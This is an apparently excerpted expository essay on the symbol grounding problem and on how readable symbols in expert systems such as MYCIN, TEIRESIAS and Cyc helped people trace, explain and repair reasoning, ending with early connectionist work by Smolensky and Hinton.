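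This condition seems too strict. Any learner needs a way to record data and a tendency to group them in some ways rather than others, because the same data allow countless groupings. If these count as meanings from outside, no machine could meet the condition, and probably no child could either, since evolution supplies the tendencies and adults supply most of the words. In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2015) argues that nothing can meet it, including Taddeo and Floridi's own later solution.

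Taddeo and Floridi ask whether a robot could ground its symbols on its own, which is a question about where the grounding came from. They do not deny that engineers can ground the symbols somehow. A horse detector trained by a person still responds to horses after the person has left.

### Robots that invent their own words

In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) accepts a milder version of the demand. In the early 1970s, a robot called Shakey could follow commands such as to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. Steels doesn't count this as a solution, because Shakey's programmers had worked out how it should recognise a pyramid and what "big" should mean. He also doesn't count robots that learn words from examples people choose, because the concepts still come from a human language. He wants robots to create both the categories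 and the words.

Steels and his colleagues in Brussels and Paris had robots play guessing games. One version uses a table with colour samples on it:

1. One of two robots becomes the speaker at random and picks a sample as the topic.
2. The speaker looks for a colour category that fits the topic and none of the other samples. Each category is a region around a typical colour. If no category works, the speaker adds a new one.
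3. The speaker says its word for the category. If it has no word, it invents one from random syllables, such as "wabado" or "bolima".
4. The hearer looks up the word, finds its own category for it and points to the sample that fits.
5. If that sample is the topic, both robots strengthen the link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. If not, they weaken the link they used. When the hearer doesn't know the word, it uses the feedback after the failed game to guess what the word means.

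Twenty agents that started with no categories or words developed a shared vocabulary and came to name colours to one another with almost total success. Naming colours also made their categories more alike. Agents that only practised telling colours apart succeeded at that, but their categories varied much more.

Taddeo and Floridi had earlier criticised a related game by Paul Vogt, arguing that it only shows how robots come to share symbols that are already grounded. This objection applies less to Steels's game, because his robots form and adjust their categories as they play. The designers still chose the task, the sensors, the rule for adding categories and what counts as success. That is too much help by Taddeo and Floridi's standard, though arguably less than a child gets.

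The bigger limitation is that these robots name single colours, while Harnad's proposal also requires a system to combine names into new descriptions. In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi suggests that the transition from directly grounded words to relations between words needs the most research. Steels reports some progress with spatial words in experiments where robots learned to mark whose point of view they meant. He leaves tense and the roles of objects in events to future work, and sets aside words such as "serendipity", which no perceptual test could ground. The experiments make a good case that the problem has been solved for colour names, but most of the vocabulary in a knowledge base is unlike colour names.

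Steels attributes part of the dispute to different uses of the word "symbol". To a philosopher, a symbol stands for something else, but a Lisp program may create hundreds of thousands of symbols without its programmer claiming that any of them stand for anything.

### Sloman's alternative: symbol tethering

Harnad and Steels both build meaning upwards from perception. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman thought this was the wrong direction. In his lecture slides *Getting meaning off the ground* (2002, last revised 2008), he describes symbol grounding as a revival of *concept empiricism*, the theory that all simple concepts come from experience of examples and that people can define all others in terms of the simple ones.

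Sloman repeats Immanuel Kant's objection that a person cannot have experiences without already having concepts. To see a triangle, for example, someone has to separate it from its background and detect that its sides are straight and form a closed shape. Other concepts, such as "not" and concepts of unobserved entities in scientific theories, have no examples to experience.

His alternative is *symbol tethering*. The relations among symbols give them part of their meaning, and links to sensors and movement make that meaning more definite. He illustrates the first part with axioms from projective geometry, a geometry in which even parallel lines meet:

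- Any two lines intersect in exactly one point.
- Any two points are joined by exactly one line.

The axioms restrict what "point" and "line" can mean, but they remain true if "point" swaps with "line" and "intersect in" swaps with "are joined by." Another axiom could settle which is which, and so could a link from one of the words to something in the world.

DOG and CAT were ambiguous in the same way until the CHASES fact distinguished them. Newman's objection also applies here, because without any link to the world the axioms fit far more than points and lines. Sloman grants that structure leaves meaning partly open, but he probably overestimates how much meaning structure alone can fix.

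Tethering is more convincing for a system that already has some links to the world, because the structure can then extend those links to symbols that have no sensor. Sloman suggests that people blind from birth understand most of what others say about colour because they know from texture and warmth how a property can vary across a surface. A knowledge base that contains "mortgage" has to work similarly, since no camera detects a mortgage. Harnad's "zebra" has no detector either, but it has a complete definition in terms of grounded names, and few everyday concepts have one. But Sloman offers tethering as a conjecture, and his slides describe no working system that tests it.

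### Are language models grounded?

A language model that learns only from text is in much the same position as Harnad's learner with all of Chinese literature. It represents each word or part of a word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and learns by predicting what comes next. Replacing symbols with numbers does not by itself connect them to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether these vectors mean anything without a human interpreter, and call this the *vector grounding problem*.

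The best-known argument that text alone is not enough to learn meaning is Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 thought experiment about a highly intelligent octopus. The octopus taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on neighbouring islands, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and starts sending its own replies. Bender and Koller expected it to fail if someone asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never seen the objects involved. Language models often answer such questions plausibly, so that prediction has not held up well. But plausible answers do not show whether the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts.

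Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's words can refer to things, and that this requires two conditions. The first is a causal chain that carries information from the thing to the model's representation of it. Text provides such a chain because the people who wrote it interacted with the world. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard about it from others.

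Second, the system must have acquired the function of getting something right about the world, which means it can also fail to do so. Training a model to predict the next word does not give it this function, because its predictions are judged only by which word comes next. But developers often train a model further by having people rank its answers, partly for truthfulness. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this further training gives the model the function of producing true statements. On their account, sensors are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

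They also report that the inner structure of language models resembles the world in some respects. For example, the vectors for colour words are arranged much like the colours themselves. They don't think this is enough for grounding, because structural matches are too easy to find, and they cite Newman among others on this point.

Their case is weaker on the second condition. People who rank answers reward what they *believe* to be true, so the training may instead give a model the function of producing answers people approve of. The two functions differ whenever people are mistaken.

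The causal chain is more secure. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) traces a similar chain from the world to human practice, then to language, and through training data to the model's parameters, but it regards any reference the model has as derived from human practice. This may sound like Harnad's complaint that a program's meanings are borrowed from people. Coelho Mollo and Millière would answer that learning from others what a word refers to is different from needing others to interpret it, and the uranium example supports them on that point.

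Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked for where in a network a word becomes linked to its surroundings. They used transcripts of speech to and by young children, with notes on what was happening at the time. They gave each word two unrelated codes, one for the notes and one for speech, so that to the network, "book" in a note and "book" in speech were as different as two gensyms.

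They trained networks from scratch to predict the next word and tested them on 100 common nouns. In one test, a note reports that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". If the network has learned the link, it should give "book" a higher probability as the next word than it does after a note about a toy. The researchers measured the link as

G = the average of log [P(spoken word | matching note) / P(spoken word | different note)]

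This is above zero when the matching note makes the word easier to predict. It was above zero for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and simple counts of which words occur together could not fully explain the result. The link depended mostly on the middle layers, where some components retrieve the relevant word from the note. The researchers found no such link in LSTMs, an older type of network.

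The notes are also words, so the network in this test links one set of symbols to another, as a dictionary does. Wu and colleagues came closer to Harnad's proposal in another test, where they replaced the notes with photographs processed by a vision network that had learned from images alone. They saw similar trends, and the network being tested could then link a word to an image that a real scene had caused. The dialogues about the photographs still came from people, so even this result would not satisfy Taddeo and Floridi.

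### Can people read a grounded symbol?

A symbol can be grounded or ungrounded, and readable or unreadable, and the systems in this debate include all four combinations. The thermometer reading stored as G1073, for example, is grounded but unreadable, while CANARY is readable but ungrounded. To illustrate the two ungrounded combinations, Johnston and Williams, in *A formal framework for the symbol grounding problem*, compare the readable symbol *nuclear_weapon*, in a knowledge base about security threats, with the nonsense name *waffle_blah*.

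| | Readable | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "Pyramid", as Shakey used it | "Wabado", as Steels's robots used it |
| **Ungrounded** | *nuclear_weapon* in a knowledge base | *waffle_blah* in the same knowledge base |

In 2009, Johnston and Williams presented a framework meant to replace appeals to intuition with claims that researchers could test. They ask what problems a system can solve with a given kind of representation, rather than whether its symbols have intrinsic meaning. They define six classes of system, each of which includes all the systems in the classes above it.

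| Class | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context-free interpretable | Every symbol has one fixed meaning | Traditional databases |
| Interpretable | Every unit that the rules work on has a meaning, which may depend on context | Cyc |
| Iconic and symbolic | Some units have meaning only in groups, and the groups resemble what they stand for | Harnad's proposal |
| Distributed | Some units have meaning only in groups, with no need for resemblance | A neural network that classifies faces by gender |
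| Unconstrained | Nothing | Robots whose neural networks turn raw sensor data directly into movements |
| Non-formal | Nothing, and the system may use its surroundings as part of its reasoning | Robots that rely on the world instead of an internal model |

In this scheme, Harnad's position is that no system in the second class can be intelligent by his standard, but at least one system in the third class can. Johnston and Williams show that each class contains the ones above it, but they only conjecture that the larger classes can solve more problems.

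They also leave open what counts as intelligence and as a thing that a symbol can stand for. The second gap matters a lot because it affects how images are classified. Images belong in the third class because a single pixel usually has no meaning of its own, but if someone read a pixel as "this spot is dark", an image would meet the requirement for the second class.

Most of the classes differ in how easily a person could interpret a system's representations, which is closer to readability than to grounding. An ordinary database belongs to the most interpretable class even if nothing connects its symbols to the world.

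*Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, a post on the Alignment Forum, also treats the two ideas as one. Its example is a hypothetical encyclopaedia written in Linear A, an ancient script that nobody can read today, and it describes the loss of the script's meaning as a loss of grounding. But on Harnad's account, the symbols in a book were never grounded in the book itself. On a causal account, the link between the writers' words and the world did not change when the last reader died. On both accounts, people lost only the ability to read the encyclopaedia.

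Grounding can still help people work out what an unreadable symbol stands for. Someone could show one of Steels's robots a series of colour samples and note which ones it calls "wabado". They would have to repeat this for each robot, because no two robots have exactly the same categories. A program with no sensors can't be tested this way, so to interpret *waffle_blah* a person would have to rely on the symbol's place in the knowledge base, the documentation or the programmer. The test is also useful when a grounded symbol has a readable label. For example, showing a robot a donkey would reveal whether its HORSE detector also responds to donkeys, which the label doesn't indicate.

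## What could people inspect and repair when they wrote the symbols?

*Expert systems* were programs of the 1970s and 1980s that reasoned from a specialist's rules of thumb. Their labels, links and documentation were often enough for people to find out why a program reached a conclusion and to change the program. The best-documented example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built to help doctors identify the bacteria causing serious infections and choose antibiotics. A doctor typed in the laboratory results and answered the program's questions.

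### How MYCIN explained its conclusions

MYCIN's knowledge consisted mainly of if-then rules. Rule 9 looks like this:

| Part | In Lisp | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | `($AND (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG) (SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS))` | The organism is Gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and round |
| Action | `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)` | There is strong evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria* |

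CNTXT stands for whichever organism the program is analyzing, and TALLY stands for how certain the premise is in this case. The 800 represents a *certainty factor* of 0.8, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the premise is definitely true.

MYCIN could print any such rule in English. Scott, Clancey and colleagues write in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that all the rules use a library of 60 basic functions, such as SAME and CONCLUDE. Each function has an English template with blanks, which the program fills with English phrases for items such as IDENTITY, so a new rule built from the same parts needs no description of its own. Because the text comes from these phrases, an engineer could rename IDENTITY as G12 and get the same explanations, as long as G12 kept the phrase.

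The program reasons backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it tries the rules that conclude something about identity. If a premise mentions a fact the program has not yet established, finding out that fact becomes a new goal, which it pursues by trying other rules or asking the doctor. It records every goal and every rule it tries, along with the reason for any failure.

In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY instead of answering, and the program printed Rule 37. The program had already established that the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). Under Rule 37, such an organism probably belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae if the patient had caught the infection outside the hospital. When the doctor typed WHY again, the program moved up to the next goal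 and printed Rule 3, which uses the family to work out the organism's identity.

The HOW command traced a conclusion back to the rule or answer that supported it. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism was facultative, it displayed Rule 27. When the doctor asked how it had established the Gram stain, it displayed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

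Doctors could also ask MYCIN about its rules, using a vocabulary of about 1,400 words. If a doctor asked how it decides that an organism might be *Pseudomonas*, for example, it listed the relevant rules and the kinds of evidence most of them use. When asked why it had *not* reached a conclusion, it looked for what had blocked the rules that would have led to it.

The main strength of these explanations is that they come from the record of what the program did, so MYCIN could not justify a question by citing a plausible rule that had played no part in asking it. But Scott and colleagues' explanation code did not read the *interpreter*, the part of the program that decides which rules to try and when. Programmers wrote their knowledge of the interpreter into the explanation code by hand, so changing one without the other could make the explanations wrong.

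### Repairing a rule base with TEIRESIAS

Reading a chain of rules also helps people find where it went wrong. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, describes TEIRESIAS, a program meant to let a medical expert correct MYCIN without knowing Lisp. In the main example, MYCIN attributes a patient's blood infection to *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert rejects *Pseudomonas* and says that MYCIN has missed two other bacteria, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. The repair then goes as follows:

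1. TEIRESIAS starts with the wrong conclusion and prints the rule behind it. Rule 184 suggests *Pseudomonas* when an organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative and its family is unknown.
2. The expert says that the rule is correct but should not have applied here, because MYCIN should have worked out that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae.
3. TEIRESIAS prints two rules that could have led to that family and marks the condition that stopped each one. The expert thinks both rules are correct and were right to fail, so a rule must be missing.
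4. The expert types one in English. If the infection is primary bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) and the culture came from a normally sterile site, there is evidence of 0.8 for the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS translates this into Lisp and back into English. Its first attempt has four conditions instead of two, and the expert corrects them in an editor.
5. TEIRESIAS compares the new rule with existing ones. Most rules about an organism's family that mention the site and the infection also mention where the organism entered the body. It proposes adding "the gastrointestinal tract", the answer already on file for this patient, and the expert agrees.
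6. The expert types a reason for the change, which TEIRESIAS stores with the author, the date and the patient's number. It then runs the case again.

All three errors are gone in the second run. MYCIN can now infer the family, so Rule 184 no longer applies, and another rule uses the family to conclude that *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* are likely.

This is about as good as a local repair gets, since one new rule fixed three errors and nobody had to change the other rules. But it was a demonstration rather than a test. Davis created the fault by deleting an existing rule, chosen to show many of TEIRESIAS's features, and the expert in the transcript is "Dr. Davis". Running the case again also checks the new rule on only one patient. The condition about the gastrointestinal tract was sure to fit this case because it came from a pattern in the other rules and from this patient's file, and only the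 expert could judge whether it was medically sound.

TEIRESIAS also rests on the assumption that the fault lies in the rules and that the interpreter works properly. An expert can report a wrong answer without finding a mistake in the reasoning, but only as a last resort. Davis recognised that the approach depends on experts understanding both the rules and how the program uses them. MYCIN's backward reasoning is simple enough to explain briefly, but Davis did not assume that every program's would be.

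Step 6 includes a request for a reason because MYCIN's experts had sometimes been astonished by an old rule that seemed to make little sense, and nobody could tell why it was there. But the reason stored in the example is only that MYCIN had failed to work out the family and so misapplied Rule 184. A later reader can learn from this which bug the new rule fixed, but not why a patient with this kind of infection is likely to have one of the Enterobacteriaceae.

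### Why the tetracycline rule is hard to understand

William Clancey, another member of the MYCIN project, found the same gap when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. Students were supposed to understand the rules because they came from human experts. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, explains why this did not work. Clancey's main example is a rule that anyone can read: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline."

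The reason for the rule is a chain of causes:

tetracycline → the drug builds up in growing bones → the permanent teeth turn dark → an undesirable change → don't give the drug

MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to children contains only the two ends of the causal chain that justifies it. The program can cite the rule but cannot explain the reason for it or determine when to break it. A doctor who knows that the drug can darken children's teeth may still give it to a child with a life-threatening infection, because death is the worse outcome. MYCIN has no representation of the teeth, so it cannot make that comparison. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that in April 1975, three months after joining the project, he wrote an essay about why this simple rule was so hard to understand.

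The experts could leave out the steps between the drug and the teeth because those steps are the same for every child, and a rule can give the right answer without checking them. Clancey found that doctors often could not explain rules they believed and followed, or explained them slowly and tentatively. It is also unclear where an explanation should stop, since explaining how the drug builds up in bone soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thought that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already understand, such as an undesirable side effect.

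Causes were not the only thing missing:

- **What a condition is for.** One rule applies to patients who are over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition is there because the authors assumed that children are not alcoholics, but in the rule it looks just like a piece of medical evidence.
- **Why the program asks questions in a certain order.** MYCIN establishes that an infection is meningitis before it considers whether bacteria caused it. That is a sensible strategy, but it exists only in the order in which the authors wrote the conditions. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in the order people entered them, which may have no reason behind it at all.
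- **Basic facts.** Nowhere does the knowledge base say that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

Clancey called his analysis "What's in a Rule?", after Woods's paper on links. Like Woods's nodes, MYCIN's rules are made of readable words whose relations to one another are unclear. The words could also change meaning, as when the people writing the rules came to use "significance" both for evidence of an infection and for a culture free of contamination. This label became misleading as people added rules, whereas a wishful mnemonic is overstated from the start. MYCIN's answers did not reveal the change because they did not depend on what the word meant.

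These gaps also make repair harder. One rule uses a table to convert the protein level in a patient's spinal fluid into evidence for or against four types of meningitis. Every number is readable, but a doctor new to MYCIN could not tell which were safe to change. An expert told Clancey in one sentence that a level below 40 suggests a virus and a level above 100 suggests bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. When Clancey and a colleague reorganised the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the people who wrote them to work out what the rules were for, so the rule base was easiest to repair for people who already knew what it left out.

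### Could people write down the reasons as well?

People could inspect and repair hand-written rules to some extent. Clancey describes a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each one to a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation for the alcoholism rule was that alcoholics have weaker defences and can inhale secretions that carry organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs. *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1985) applies a similar idea to repair, describing a system that uses stored justifications to propose possible reasons why a rule failed. The earlier TEIRESIAS relied on the user to work out the reason.

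The tetracycline rule shows that reasons are extra knowledge, which somebody has to write and check. It does not show that hand-written knowledge must lack them. Clancey noted that writing them could turn a medical expert into "a taxonomist of his or her own knowledge". He also doubted that MYCIN should diagnose patients by reasoning through causes, because many steps in an infection cannot be observed directly.

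A written reason can also be wrong. Medical students used to learn that bacteria "eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Researchers later discredited the explanation, but the sign is still useful. If someone had stored the rule and its explanation in a knowledge base, the program would have given a readable but false reason for a good rule.

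### What Cyc's entries look like

MYCIN had hundreds of rules covering one area of medicine. Lenat's Cyc project tried to encode common sense in the same way. Lenat (1995) gives examples of what people entered: someone has to be awake to eat, nobody can remember events that have not happened yet, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, though half a table is not a table. Textbooks and encyclopaedias rarely say such things because their readers already know them.

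The entries are in a formal language called CycL. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show how they work with a simplified example. In logical notation, the entry for "people love their children" is

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

This means that for any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y. Suppose someone sees their daughter take her first step, and a user asks whether that person is smiling. The program can combine this entry with five others:

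1. A daughter is one of a person's children, so this person loves her.
2. People who see an event know who did what, so this person knows that she walked.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. Learning that a loved one has accomplished something significant makes people happy.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so this person is smiling.

Formally, the program assumes that the person is *not* smiling and derives a contradiction. But some parents do not love their children, and most entries in Cyc hold only by default, so Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument rather than a proof.

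Cyc's staff found many of these facts by looking at what ordinary writing leaves out. If a horse is led into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse, or to the barn if "head" is replaced with "roof". The staff would record that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then make each entry as general as they could, for example by changing "horses" to "animals". One software tool helped them generalise, and another flagged existing entries that seemed to contradict a new one. Often each entry was true only in a certain period or setting, so Cyc assigns entries to *contexts*, about 10,000 of which have names. The program can name several Jedi in the Star Wars context and still answer that there are none in the real world.

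### What Cyc cost

By 1995, Lenat's team had spent about 100 person-years entering about a million facts and rules, or *assertions*, involving some 100,000 concepts. In *Cyc*, a critical history published in 2025, Liu puts the total after 40 years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is roughly $7 and eight minutes of work per rule, although the totals also cover the software.

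These figures also allow a rough check on one of the project's main hopes. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a blog post that quotes Liu's summary, Lenat expected that once people had entered enough knowledge, Cyc would learn by reading and running its own experiments. Entering knowledge should then have become much faster, but the pace rose by only about half, from about 10,000 entries per person-year up to 1995 to about 15,000 after that.

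The number of entries is an imperfect measure, because one good entry can replace many others. For instance, 10,000 types of living thing make about 50 million pairs, and Cyc could have needed a separate entry for each pair to record facts such as that no moose is a mouse. Its staff instead used a single rule: assume that two groups in the biological classification have no members in common unless one is part of the other. Still, nothing in the figures suggests that Cyc ever took over most of the work.

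Money also influenced what people entered. In MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp*, Lenat estimates that perhaps half of the funding for Cycorp, Cyc's developer, paid for work that advanced the company's main goal.

### What was inspection worth at that size?

Lenat and Marcus's main argument for Cyc is that people can check its reasoning. Cyc records every step of its reasoning, with the source of each fact and rule, and can translate the record into stiff but readable English. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives an example where this could matter a lot. Cyc identified a possible case of insider dealing partly from an organisational chart showing that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, and from the assumption that people who sit next to each other know each other. An investigator can see that this assumption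 connects the two suspects, and a defence lawyer can dispute it.

Lenat and Marcus also describe a medical project with the Cleveland Clinic. Researchers had many statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, most of which were probably noise. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link, for example from a mutation through a protein to weakened bones. Some chains led to further predictions, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in patients' records. The readable steps therefore gave people a way to test an answer as well as an explanation of it.

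It is hard to predict what Cyc will conclude from reading individual entries. In a single step of reasoning, its tens of millions of entries could produce tens of billions of conclusions, too many for anyone to review in advance. Entries also override one another. For example, if Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, one entry suggests that he speaks Spanish at home. But Cyc also has a more specific entry, that most people in Vitoria speak Basque, which overrides the first. Someone who reads only the first entry will predict Cyc's answer incorrectly.

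A long argument can also lead to an error when each step is only usually true. Lenat and Marcus accept this, and they say that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each of 100 steps were 99% reliable and the errors were independent, the whole chain would hold only about 37% of the time. A person can check every step in the record, but they might all look fine even when the conclusion is wrong.

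Cyc's search process is also harder to read than its entries. Its general-purpose program for logical reasoning was so slow that it timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and Lenat's team switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper. Cyc relies instead on over 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, many with their own copies of the knowledge in another form. For example, one stores in advance every place that contains Austin, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without following a chain of links. Whether Cyc finds an answer depends on these programs and on time limits as well as on the entries, so a person who wants to know why it failed to reach an obvious conclusion may find nothing wrong in the knowledge base.

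### Was Cyc a success?

Lenat and Marcus admit that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, that Cyc is often too slow, and that it handles ordinary language less well than chatbots. They propose combining it with language models so that each can check the other. Their argument that chatbots need Cyc is weaker now than when they made it. In 2023 they reported that ChatGPT gave a wrong answer when asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. Language models have since become much better at such questions without anyone entering the facts by hand. The argument about checking remains stronger, because a correct answer does not come with a reliable record of how the model reached it.

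Liu concludes that Cyc failed and that there is still no evidence of general intelligence in it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which also favours reasoning with explicit rules, describes the response to Cyc outside Cycorp as lukewarm and notes that Cyc is proprietary, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much the knowledge base covers. This weakens the case for Cyc's transparency, because even if every symbol is readable, most researchers have not been able to read them.

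Others still think the goal was right. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and 30 co-authors (2025) call for a new general-purpose knowledge resource and write that the ambition behind Cyc persists in AI. A community effort would address the problem of access, though not the cost.

Liu is right that Cyc failed as a route to general intelligence, since the acceleration that Lenat predicted did not happen in forty years. But that failure is little evidence about whether hand-written entries are worth having where people must be able to check a decision. Lenat and Marcus give examples which suggest that the entries can be worth having there, but they report no measurements of how quickly or reliably people find mistakes in Cyc using its records.

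In MYCIN and Cyc, what people could do with readable symbols varied by task:

| Task | What readable symbols gave | What they did not give |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing an answer | The facts and rules behind it | The reasons for the order of the search, or for an answer the program never found |
| Making a repair | Local edits, sometimes without programming | Assurance that an edit is right for other cases |
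| Explaining a rule | The rule in plain English | The reason for the rule, or when to break it, unless someone had written that down too |
| Reviewing the whole system | Any single entry, for people with access | A way to foresee what millions of entries will produce together |

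## Should the smallest unit of knowledge stand for a whole concept?

The people who wrote MYCIN's rules and Cyc's entries used whole concepts, such as "meningitis" or "parent", and the programs stored one symbol for each. In the 1980s, a growing group of researchers argued that this unit was too large. They were reviving *connectionism*, which models thinking with neural networks. In many of their networks, a concept was a pattern of activity spread over many small units, so it had no single symbol to look up.

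A *unit* in such a network holds a number called its activity. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a *weight*, which changes during training. To set its activity, a unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and applies a fixed formula to the total.

### One atom for each concept

In *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* (1992), the philosopher David Chalmers separates two roles that a symbol has in a classical program. It is a *computational token*, the smallest thing that the program's rules work on, and a *representation*, something that people interpret as standing for a thing or concept. The Lisp symbol ELEPHANT has both roles. In the networks Chalmers discusses, the tokens are units and connections, while the representations are patterns of activity over many units. A system is *subsymbolic* if it computes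 on pieces smaller than its representations.

By this definition, a network with one unit per concept is symbolic, and an ordinary computer can run a subsymbolic model. Chalmers argues that storing ELEPHANT as a string of bits does not make a Lisp program subsymbolic, because the computer always handles those bits as a block and a different string would do just as well. In a network, each unit in a pattern has its own effect on other units.

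The philosopher Andy Clark made a similar distinction in the 1989 book *Microcognition*. Clark calls a system *semantically transparent* if the parts it computes on map neatly onto the concepts people use to describe the task. MYCIN qualifies because its rules about Gram-negative organisms contain a token for being Gram-negative.

A semantically transparent system can still be unreadable. If an engineer replaced every label in MYCIN with a gensym, the neat mapping would still exist, but a newcomer might never find it. A list of the original labels would solve that problem. For a system that is not semantically transparent, such a list may be impossible, because the parts may not match any concepts that people already have.

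### Coffee as a pattern of features

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky set out the theory behind the smaller units in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). Smolensky thought written rules were ideal for knowledge that many people share, such as physics or law. Anyone can read them and check whether a conclusion follows, and beginners can apply them with little experience. An expert's intuition has none of these advantages, and Smolensky rejected the usual assumption that it consists of similar rules followed unconsciously. Programs built on that assumption had turned out brittle, and writing down all the rules seemed impractical for areas such as common sense. The doctors who could not explain to Clancey the rules they followed are some evidence for this view.

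Smolensky proposed that intuition works at a *subconceptual* level, on features finer than the concepts people consciously use. For example, a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs represented "go" as a pattern over many sound features that few English speakers would use to describe the word, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

A second example shows how a concept might be found within a pattern. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist and critic of connectionism, had suggested in a 1984 debate that the pattern for coffee is the pattern for a cup with coffee minus the pattern for a cup without coffee. Smolensky tried this with a made-up set of features, where 1 means active:

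| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with a flat top | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column represents coffee, but only coffee in a cup. Starting from a can, a tree or a man with coffee would leave a different pattern. Coffee on a tree, for instance, is not a liquid. Smolensky compared the coffee patterns to members of a family, who resemble one another without all sharing the same features. In a Lisp program, COFFEE is the same symbol everywhere and the symbols around it supply the context, whereas in Smolensky's account the context changes the pattern itself.

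The example makes such patterns look easier to read than they are. As Smolensky admits, "hot liquid" is an ordinary concept, and a real network would use finer features. Even in this example, the features divide only approximately between cup and coffee, because "brown liquid touching porcelain" describes the two together.

Smolensky's central hypothesis is that a complete and exact account of intuitive thinking exists only at the level of a network's units. On this view, descriptions in terms of concepts are incomplete or only approximate, much as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. If so, someone who correctly labelled every pattern in a network still could not predict exactly what it would do. Smolensky thought a substantial test of the hypothesis was at least a decade away.

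### Hinton's family trees

People had chosen the sound features for the past-tense network. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) showed that a network could learn useful features by itself.

Hinton drew family trees for 12 English and 12 Italian people. The trees had the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. The trees gave 104 facts using 12 relations, such as father, aunt and nephew. The network received a person and a relation and had to activate the unit for each correct answer. For Colin and "aunt", it had to activate two units because Colin has two aunts.

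Each person and each relation had a separate input unit. The network had no information about anyone's name, age or nationality, and at the start any two people were equally different, so the inputs were in effect gensyms. The 24 units for people fed into just six units, so the network had to describe people with shared features. The 12 units for relations fed into another six. Signals then passed through a layer of 12 units and a layer of six to the 24 output units, one for each person.

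Each unit *j* above the input layer computed its activity in two steps:

x_j = Σ_i y_i w_ji

y_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−x_j))

Here y_i is the activity of unit *i* in the layer below, and w_ji is the weight of the connection from *i* to *j*. The second step turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Hinton trained the network with *back-propagation*, which works backwards from the output errors to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect them, then adjusts the weights to reduce them.

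After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, the network answered all 100 correctly. Hinton then tested it on the four facts left out of training. It got all four right in one run and three in another, which started from different random weights. Remembering which people occurred together would not have worked, because in training the person in each test question had appeared with other answers but never with the correct one.

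The more interesting result was what the six units for people had come to encode:

- Unit 1 mainly separated English people from Italians.
- Unit 2 encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate activity for the middle one.
- Unit 6 encoded which branch of the family a person belonged to.

The network learned these features without being given them, because they helped it answer the questions. In these trees, for example, a wife and her husband always belong to the same generation, so knowing the wife's generation narrows down who her husband could be. Hinton calls a step like this a *micro-inference*.

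None of the six units encoded the person's sex, though most people would probably have listed it as a useful feature. The network could answer without it because the relation alone determines the sex of the answer; anyone's aunt, for example, is a woman. One of the six units for relations did encode the sex of the answer.

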